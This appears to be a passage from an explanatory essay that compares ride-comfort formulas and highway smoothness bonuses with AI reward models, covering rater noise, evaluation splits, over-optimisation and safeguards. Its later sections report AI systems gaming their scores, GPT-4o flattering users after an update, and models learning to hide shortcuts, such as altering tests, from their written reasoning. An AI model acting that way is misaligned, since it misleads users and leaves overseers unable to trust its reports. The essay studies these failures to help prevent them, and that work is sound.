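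It is also the correlation you would expect between two independent sets of ratings of the same cars. If the errors have nothing to do with the metric, x, they add to the spread of the ratings without helping the metric to predict them. The correlation therefore shrinks:

correlation of x with y = correlation of x with t × √reliability

The correlation of x with t can't be higher than 1, so the highest correlation any metric can reach with the ratings is √reliability, known as the noise ceiling. With a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. By the cut-offs of Guastadisegni and colleagues, a perfect metric would then only just count as a good match, not a strong one.

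Averaging more raters raises the ceiling. If one rater's reliability is 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of eight:

8 × 0.3 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 2.4 / 3.1 ≈ 0.77

The ceiling is then √0.77, or about 0.88.

| Raters in the average | Reliability | Highest correlation | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
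| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With raters like these, a true R² of 0.9 would require averaging ratings from at least 21 people. A measured R² above the ceiling is a warning sign, because the ceiling limits only the underlying relationship, and a small sample or an overfitted model can exceed it through chance patterns in the data.

Reliability depends on the cars as well as the raters. It falls when the rides are similar, because the true scores vary less while the errors stay the same size.

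The right measure of reliability also depends on what the model predicts. The Cieslak networks predicted individual ratings and had information about each person, so they could learn steady differences between people. The relevant measure is therefore how consistently one person rates the same ride. If two such ratings correlated at 0.7, the ceiling on the correlation between predictions and ratings would be 0.84, and a correlation of 0.95 would mean that the network had memorised some of the errors in the ratings. The studies would need to measure repeatability to settle this.

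### Three kinds of new case

A prediction can face tests of increasing difficulty, depending on what is new.

| What is new | Test for a ride formula | Test for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings | Other drivers rate the same cars | Other people judge the same pairs of answers |
| The items | The formula predicts ratings of unseen cars of the same type | The model judges answers to unseen prompts from the same source |
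| The type of item | A formula for saloons predicts ratings of sport-utility vehicles | The model judges another language, subject or chatbot |

The first test shows whether the model has fitted the quirks of one jury. It can't show whether a metric works on another car, because the metric has the same values in both datasets.

For the second test, engineers with few cars can use cross-validation. They leave out one car, fit the formula to the rest, predict the missing ratings, and repeat this for every car. If they tested each car with several suspension settings, they should leave out all of a car's settings together. They also have to choose the metrics again each time, because otherwise the left-out car will have influenced which metrics are in the formula.

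Developers need to split reward model data with the same care. If one person ranks four answers to a prompt, the ranking produces six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them. A developer who splits the pairs at random will probably test the model on some answers it was trained on. Putting all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set avoids this.

The third test matters most to a company that wants one formula for its whole range. Guastadisegni and colleagues describe a check by Lu, Ma and Guo, who found that the correlations between ratings and metrics were very similar across different types of vehicle, including saloons and sport-utility vehicles.

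That is encouraging, but similar correlations don't guarantee that one formula works for both types. Suppose saloons follow the line 9 − 2x exactly, and sport-utility vehicles follow 7.5 − 2x. The correlation is perfect in both groups, yet the saloon formula's predictions would be 1.5 points too high for every sport-utility vehicle, though still in the right order. If the slopes differed as well, the formula would also give the wrong figure for how much an improvement raises the rating. A stricter check is to fit the formula on one type and measure its errors, in points, on the other.

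A range of preferred steering values from one study can transfer badly to another. Nybacka and colleagues compare preferred values for how quickly a car turns in response to the steering wheel at small steering angles. For mid-size (D-class) cars, a 2002 analysis by King and colleagues gave 20 to 25 degrees per second for every 100 degrees of steering, while one of the project's own data sets gave 29.5 to 33.5. The studies used different cars and drivers, so the gap may not come from changing taste alone, but a formula fitted to the older data would have given lower scores to the cars that the later drivers liked best.

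### Held-out accuracy of reward models

Developers of reward models routinely set aside some pairs of answers before training and use them to test the model. They count how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

Rater error limits this accuracy too. If people report their real preference with probability p, a model that always knew the real preference would match their choices only p of the time. More generally, if the model is right about the real preference with probability q, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, its measured accuracy is:

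accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and a single judgment is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). The model scores 74% when tested against single judgments. It scores about 82% when tested against the majority of three such judgments, which is right 89.6% of the time. So we can learn little about a model from its accuracy figure without some measure of how reliable the test labels are.

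For example, the few repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that the maximum possible accuracy on strong preferences is very roughly 85%, so its model's accuracy of 72.8% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

The size of the test also matters. With 1,000 independent pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so a one-point lead could easily be chance.

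### Length, style and divided opinions

A reward model can get many held-out pairs right for the wrong reason. If people chose the longer answer in 65% of the pairs, a model that only counted words would be 65% accurate, even on new prompts. Like the accuracy of a table of average ratings for each road, the accuracy of this rule is worth reporting beside the model's. Developers can also report accuracy separately for pairs where the better answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Wang and colleagues exposed the weakness in their English-language model this way.

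*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this problem. It pairs correct answers with versions that contain subtle errors, and presents each in a concise style, a detailed style and a detailed style with formatting. When the style favoured the wrong answer, even leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Newer models may do better. Ordinary held-out pairs from the same raters would not reveal the fault, because the raters' preference for long answers affects both the training and test data.

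*Artificial Hivemind* found that reward models did worse on answers that divided people. The noise ceiling also shows how much of this drop could be statistical. Suppose, for illustration, that one rating has a reliability of 0.3 across a varied set of answers but only 0.05 across a set that people disagree about. An average of 25 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.91 in the first set and 0.57 in the second, so the ceiling would fall from 0.96 to 0.75.

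To tell this apart from a real weakness in the reward models, researchers could split the 25 raters at random into two groups and correlate the groups' averages. The correlation estimates the reliability for a smaller group, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to a figure for all 25. If the reward models fall further below the ceiling on divisive answers than on others, they really are worse at judging divisive answers.

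### Benchmarks and the trained policy

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same items. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than its predecessor, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average. For most questions, the model has to score one good answer above three worse ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Most of the prompts are new and come from real users, which reduces the risk that a model has already trained on them.

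One part of the benchmark contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model should score all the correct answers above the wrong ones, without scoring one correct answer much higher than the others. Ordinary pairs with a single winner don't test this.

Scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted well how good a reward model was at picking the best of several chatbot answers. They predicted less reliably how well a policy trained with that reward model would perform. A reward model with a high score could produce a poor policy if the two were built from different base models. In terms of the three tests, the policy's answers were a new type of item.

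In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. A model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate as a model that scores them 5 and 0. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy tends to write. The paper also showed that the same reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. A developer choosing between reward models should therefore have people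 judge some answers from the policy it plans to train, then run a short training trial with each of the best candidates.

### Dozens of cars and thousands of pairs

Reward models learn from far more data than ride formulas do.

| Work | Items judged | People | Test on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crolla and colleagues | 16 configurations of a prototype | 8 | None reported |
| Cieslak and colleagues, 2020 | One car on five roads | 10 | None reported |
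| Cieslak and colleagues, 2019 | One car on five roads | 22 | Six new people |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 samples, each with a pair of answers | More than 6,400 | New pairs and public benchmarks |

Liu and colleagues went further with *Skywork-Reward-V2*, training on 26 million pairs that people and AI models had selected together.

The number of adjustable weights grew even faster than the data. The best network in the 2020 ride study had about five weights for each sample, while a reward model with 70 billion parameters and 40,476 samples has about 1.7 million. Such reward models predict unseen pairs well, even though that ratio alone would suggest severe overfitting. They start from a language model that has already learned a great deal about text, so training on human judgments only has to adjust what it has learned. A ride network usually starts from random weights. The ratio of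 weights to samples can't show how well a model will predict new cases, so a high ratio is a reason to ask for a test on new data.

A large number of pairs can also come from a small number of sources. The answers in Wang and colleagues' 40,476 pairs came from 17 language models. That is plenty of data for judging new answers from those 17. For predicting how well the reward model will judge answers from an eighteenth, the effective sample size is closer to 17, which is about the size of a good study of steering feel, than to 40,476. Developers can test this as engineers test a new car, by leaving out every answer from one language model, training on the rest, and measuring the accuracy on the answers they left out.

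## Using the score as a target

Researchers who test a scoring formula on new cars or new answers usually assume that nobody is trying to raise the score. That assumption fails when a highway agency pays builders for a good score, or when software tunes a suspension or a chatbot to get one. The road, suspension or chatbot then changes in response to the formula, sometimes in ways that were rare when researchers fitted it to people's ratings. US highway agencies have paid for smoothness for decades, so their experience shows what can happen.

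### Ride Number and its panels

In the 1980s, Michael Janoff ran two studies in which panels of ordinary people rated roads in several US states from 0 (worst) to 5 (best). Researchers also measured the height of the road surface along both wheel tracks. Panels are too expensive to send over a whole road network, and their standards change over time, so agencies wanted a formula to replace them.

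Other researchers later combined Janoff's data with results from a Minnesota panel and produced Ride Number (RN):

RN = 5 × exp(−160 × PTRN)

PTRN is the RMS slope of the road surface after a filter removes hills and very fine texture. The filter is most sensitive to waves about 6 metres long.

| PTRN | Ride Number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 4.26 |
| 0.002 | 3.63 |
| 0.003 | 3.09 |

Because the formula is nonlinear, the choice of scale affects what a payment encourages. Lowering PTRN from 0.003 to 0.002 adds 0.54 points, while lowering it from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 0.63. An agency that paid a fixed sum per point would pay 17% more for the same reduction in PTRN on the smoother road.

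Across 140 sites, Ride Number explained 85% of the variation in the panels' average ratings. The main alternative, the International Roughness Index (IRI), explained 65% after conversion to the same scale. The researchers seem to have developed Ride Number on these same sites, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

A panel's ratings also depend on what its members are asked to rate. In an experiment by Michigan's transportation department, people asked to rate the ride gave different ratings in luxury and compact cars, while people asked to rate the road gave similar ratings in both.

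### A simulated car at 80 km/h

To calculate IRI, a computer simulates one corner of a car driving over the measured surface at 80 km/h. The simulation includes part of the body, a spring, a damper, a wheel and a tyre. The program adds up all the movement between the wheel and the body, then divides by the distance travelled. An IRI of 2 metres per kilometre means the simulated suspension moved a total of 2 metres for every kilometre of road.

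Agencies used to measure this movement with meters in real cars, but the results differed between cars and changed as each car aged. The simulated car doesn't age, and its designers gave it more damping than most real cars have so that the index would not depend too heavily on the frequencies at which one type of car bounces. They tuned it to match the old meters rather than passengers' ratings.

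A later experiment in south-eastern Michigan tested how well IRI predicts the vibration that reaches a driver. Engineers drove a sedan, a sport-utility vehicle (SUV) and a full-sized van over 29 sections of urban and low-speed road, with sensors at the seat, backrest and floor. They weighted the readings by frequency and combined them into one total. The table shows how much of the variation in that total each index explained when calculated from the road profile under the left wheels.

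| Index | Sedan | SUV | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRI | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| Ride Number | 84% | 85% | 58% |
| Simulated car at the real speed, movement per second | 90% | 87% | 77% |

More than 90% of the runs were at 40 to 72 km/h, so IRI's fixed speed was too high for most of them. The third index corrects this, and it helped most with the van. But all three indices leave out part of what a driver feels. In 453 of the 497 runs, the worst second of vertical vibration at the seat was at least 1.5 times as strong as the run's average, so a single figure for the whole section could miss an important jolt.

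The engineers could predict a vehicle's vibration better with a model of that particular vehicle. A detailed model of the van explained 94% of the variation in the van's vertical seat vibration but only 78% of the variation in the SUV's. They recommended the third index in the table because it suits many vehicles, even though another version matched the total vibration slightly better in all three vehicles.

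These figures show how well IRI predicts vibration, which in turn only partly predicts people's ratings. Suppose vibration explains 90% of the variation in ratings, roughly as in the study by Healey and colleagues. If the errors in the two predictions are unrelated, IRI would explain about 81% of the variation in ratings for the sedan (0.90 × 0.90) and 58% for the van (0.64 × 0.90). Someone who improves a road's IRI can therefore be fairly confident of reducing vibration in a sedan, but less confident of pleasing the people in a van.

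### Paying for smooth roads

US highway agencies commonly pay a bonus to contractors who build smoother roads than the contract requires, and deduct money for rougher ones. *PCC Pavement Smoothness* (Grogg and Smith, 2001) reported that 45 of 52 agencies had a smoothness specification for new concrete roads. *Assessing IRI vs. PI as a Measure of Pavement Smoothness* (Nemmers, Gagarin and Mekemson, 2006) lists bonuses of up to $1,200 per tenth of a mile in Kansas and up to 7% of the contract price for the paving in Pennsylvania.

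Most agencies measured new concrete with a profilograph, a 25-foot (7.6-metre) beam on wheels with a measuring wheel in the middle. The device draws a trace of the surface. Engineers traditionally laid a "blanking band" 0.2 inches (5 mm) wide along the trace and counted only the deviations that extended beyond it. The total, in inches per mile, is the profile index.

Suppose the trace has a ripple every 10 feet that rises 0.05 inches above the centre line and falls the same distance below it. The whole ripple fits inside the band, so the profile index is 0, a perfect score. Without the band, each ripple would add 0.1 inches. A mile has 528 of them, so the index would be about 53 inches per mile, well above the common limit of 30 for measurements without a band.

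GOMACO World's *The Zero-Blanking Band For Rideability* (2000), an article from a maker of paving machines, reports a similar case in Pennsylvania. The state's chief highway engineer said the state had paid significant bonuses for roads that drivers found rough. The roads had "chatter" of less than 0.2 inches. A Wisconsin engineer described roughness that people could see on the trace and feel on the road, but that lay entirely inside the blanking band.

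The payments gave contractors no reason to remove small ripples, and neither engineer accused them of adding ripples deliberately. A policy in training can likewise exploit its score without intending to cheat.

Some agencies responded by reducing the band to zero so that every deviation counts. Nemmers and colleagues list Kansas, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Texas as using a zero band for asphalt. Contractors adapted to this measure as well. A paving superintendent in South Dakota told GOMACO World that the crew tried to avoid making very rough grooves in the concrete because the small counts add up. Those grooves help tyres grip. The article has no grip measurements, so it doesn't show that the roads became more slippery, but an agency that pays for smoothness should check grip separately.

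A zero band also can't correct for the length of the profilograph's beam. Pavers follow a string or cable stretched between posts, and if it sags between posts 50 feet apart, the road can end up with waves of that length. Drivers may feel these waves, but a 25-foot profilograph can miss them. IRI includes them, which is one reason agencies began to adopt it for new roads.

Despite these faults, the payments seem to have achieved much of their purpose. Grogg and Smith report that smoothness specifications made new roads much smoother and more consistent. The Federal Highway Administration's *Achieving a High Level of Smoothness in Concrete Pavements* (2005) found that roads built smoother stayed smoother for longer. Its survey of state and industry staff found no evidence that contractors were making concrete less durable by changing the mix to get a smooth surface, although people in the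 industry might be reluctant to report this. Another weakness is that concrete slabs can change shape within three months of paving, after the agency has taken the reading that determines the bonus.

In many states, contractors took that reading themselves. Nemmers and colleagues asked people in several states about cheating and concluded that no system is tamper-proof. They suggest certifying equipment and operators, requiring contractors to hand over the raw data, having third parties check about 10% of projects at random, and imposing stiff penalties. The penalties need to be stiff because these checks would miss most cheating. If a false reading earns an extra $10,000 and the contractor has a 10% chance of being caught, cheating pays on average unless the penalty is more than $90,000 (0.9 × 10,000 / 0.1).

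Documented fraud in smoothness measurements is harder to find than these warnings suggest. The US Department of Justice has settled allegations that asphalt companies in Ohio submitted copied test data, but that case involved the asphalt mix and quality control tests, not smoothness bonuses. There is better evidence that honest contractors can earn bonuses for work that customers dislike.

### What a soft suspension gives up

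The simulated car behind IRI can also show what happens when software tunes a suspension for comfort alone. On a road whose slope varies randomly, the mean square of the body's vertical acceleration is proportional to:

k²(1 + m)/c + tc

Here k is the stiffness of the suspension spring, c is the damping, t is the stiffness of the tyre and m is the mass of the wheel assembly, all divided by the mass of the body. IRI uses k = 63.3, c = 6, t = 653 and m = 0.15. The first term falls as damping increases and the second rises, so acceleration is lowest at an intermediate value:

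c = k × √((1 + m)/t) ≈ 2.7

The table compares four settings, with IRI's standard car as 100. It gives RMS values without frequency weighting.

| Setting | Body acceleration | Variation in tyre load | Suspension travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulated car | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Damping chosen for the least acceleration | 86 | 127 | 150 |
| Spring half as stiff, damping chosen again | 61 | 176 | 213 |
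| Damping chosen for the steadiest tyre load | 111 | 98 | 86 |

The softest car has 39% less body acceleration than the standard one, so it would score best on a ride formula based on acceleration. But the load on its tyres varies 76% more. A tyre grips badly when it presses lightly on the road, so the car would be worse at braking and cornering on a rough surface. Its suspension also needs more than twice as much room to move. With no other limits, an optimiser would keep softening the spring and damper, because in this model acceleration reaches zero only when nothing connects the body to the wheel.

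Ride engineers avoid this by treating comfort as one of several requirements. Guastadisegni and colleagues include good road holding in their definition of good ride, along with isolation from bumps and control of body motion. They also mention that a well-designed ride can make mediocre handling appealing to the driver. That may help sales, but it means a driver's approval can't replace measuring how well the car grips.

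Tuning a suspension directly on people's preferences, as Catenaro and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem. It removes the error in the formula that links acceleration to opinion, but someone who compares two settings on an ordinary drive may never brake hard on a bumpy bend, and so may choose the softer setting without discovering its main fault. Engineers can instead use preferences to choose among settings that already meet a fixed standard for tyre load and suspension travel.

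### When a reward model's score rises and quality falls

AI researchers call the equivalent problem over-optimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed it with human raters in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and varied how strongly they optimised each one for the reward model's score. Moderate optimisation produced summaries that people preferred. With much more, the predicted preference kept rising but people's actual preference fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored higher were the ones people liked less.

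Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices and optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more training data allowed more improvement before the decline.

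One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d(a − bd)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives these results:

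| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 150 answers. Choosing from ten gives 83% of the maximum gain. Choosing from 10,000 requires a thousand times as many answers as choosing from ten and gives a slightly worse result.

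Ordinary random error in a reward model would not produce this decline. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and an unrelated error, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers would score about 3.5 points above average, of which only 1.8 would be real quality. The best-scoring of 10,000 would score about 5.4 points above average, of which 2.7 would be real quality. Quality would fall short of the score, but it would still improve. A decline requires errors that grow faster than quality at the top of the scale, for example because an unusual style of answer scores higher than it deserves. Such answers may be too rare to affect a test on ordinary held-out pairs.

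Over-optimisation persists in better models. In the 2026 rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the trained medical model won when judges used the rubric and lost when they didn't. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* that repeatedly revising work to raise an AI judge's score can amplify the judge's early mistakes. They used AI agents to turn data into charts and written insights, after first checking their judge against four human experts.

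The check was sensible but easier than the task the judge is used for. For each judge, the experts compared five reports, taken at regular intervals from the lowest score to the highest. On one dataset, the strictest judge's ranking had an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 with the experts', which means the judge and the experts ordered about 78% of the pairs the same way. But an optimiser works at the top of the range, where the judge has to distinguish an excellent report from a very good one. Agreement would probably be lower there, as it is with similar cars.

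### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* describes over-optimisation in a product with hundreds of millions of users. After an update released on April 25, 2025, GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a small change in them could reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering sentence lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises the new reward by 3. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the new one 20%, adding the sentence changes the total by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2,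 so training discourages it. If the weights are 70% and 30%, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Because its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' vague warning. It relied on the results, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

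The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had trained the model partly on users' approval, so approval from another group of users was not an independent check. It was like using a second profilograph to test a road built to earn a profilograph bonus. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they were a different kind of evidence.

The episode doesn't prove that expert testers are generally right. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often the testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, their warning about this one would mean little.

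### Hiding the evidence of a shortcut

Developers can also damage a useful measurement by training against it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating on a task, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the code. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

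Someone who saw only the first number would have thought the penalty was working well. The second number suggests that the penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which would make them harder to find. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a coding agent with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the agent still cheated often but no longer revealed its intention.

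A highway agency would face a similar problem if it fined contractors for every bump recorded in their own logs. Some contractors would build smoother roads, but others would leave bumps out of the logs. A measurement that developers need to detect problems is more useful if training never rewards the model for changing it.

### Fresh ratings of the new answers

The most direct safeguard is to have people judge what the policy writes after training. This is how Stiennon and colleagues discovered that their later policies had become worse. In Pennsylvania, drivers' complaints provided the same kind of check.

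A few hundred comparisons are enough to detect a large error. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new policy's answers 65% of the time. With 200 independent comparisons against the old policy, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. If people have no preference, the result will probably be between 43% and 57%, well below the prediction, and the developer should then stop and find out why. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take thousands of comparisons.

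Fresh ratings can also improve the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected new comparisons of their latest policies' answers and updated the reward model and policy about once a week. When they kept the total amount of training data the same, raters preferred the policy whose data included the newer comparisons. The new data covers the kinds of answers the policy has started to write, where the old reward model is most likely to be wrong.

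The raters should include people who haven't spent weeks reading the policy's answers. Bridgelall found that regular bus passengers had got used to the roughness of their route, which biased their ratings. Regular raters of a chatbot could stop noticing a phrase that annoys a new user. And if raters have always preferred flattery, collecting new ratings from the same people won't reveal the problem.

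### Limits on optimisation

Developers can also limit how far training moves the policy. The usual method subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. In its standard form, the policy maximises:

average score − β × KL

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule gives each answer its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

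Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's answers is flattering, and the reward model wrongly scores flattering answers 5 points above all others. The table shows how often the best policy under each penalty would flatter.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

Lowering the penalty β from 1 to 0.5 turns an occasional fault into the policy's normal behaviour. A developer who had tested it at β = 1 could easily underestimate the risk.

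The penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Gao and colleagues found that it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, so its effect was much like stopping the training earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a reward model makes extremely large errors often enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty, while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have errors of this kind.

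Developers therefore need a way to decide when to stop training. They can save copies of the policy along the way and have people compare them. If raters prefer the halfway copy over the final one, developers should release the halfway copy, even though its score is lower.

### More than one score

If two reward models have different faults, an answer that exploits one may still score badly on the other. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several reward models and scored each answer by either the lowest of their scores or the average, reduced according to how much the models disagreed. This approach almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, it worked when combined with a small drift penalty. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model stood in for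 people.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less optimistic results. Ensembles of reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles worked better when their models had been trained separately from the start, beginning with the training on general text, than when the models differed only in the final stage.

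How a developer combines the scores also matters. OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal as another proxy, but including it in the total weakened the main reward's existing protection against flattery. If OpenAI had required a minimum score on each measure, high approval could not have made up for flattery, provided that one of the measures detected it. Similarly, car makers reject a comfortable suspension if it fails a road-holding test.

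Gan and colleagues used separate AI judges at different stages, so that a poor plan or chart could be dropped before the agents built a report on it. With the same number of calls to AI models, the average score of the final reports rose from 61.64 to 65.86 out of 100. However, the final judge ran on a smaller model than the one they had compared with human experts. Some of the gain could therefore come from flaws in the judge's scoring rather than better reports, and only human ratings of the final reports can show how much.

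### Final approval by people

Car makers use formulas to reject poor designs early, but trained drivers still sign off new cars. The drivers can notice a fault that no metric covers and judge how the ride, steering and noise work together in the finished car.

OpenAI moved towards this practice after withdrawing the update. It said it would formally approve each model's behaviour before release and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good, and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

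This safeguard has less experimental evidence than the others. The case for it rests mainly on long practice in the car industry and on failures such as GPT-4o's, where nobody can rerun the decision to see what a different rule would have done. Developers could collect better evidence by asking testers to record a verdict on every update before seeing the other results, then comparing those verdicts with the problems users report later. After a few dozen updates, developers would know how often a warning was justified and how much weight to give the next one.

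Testers also need to see more than the finished answer. A test driver can feel a badly controlled bounce, but someone reading a program's output may be unable to tell that the model altered a test to get it. For tasks like these, the people who approve a release need a record of what the model did and results from tests it could not change.
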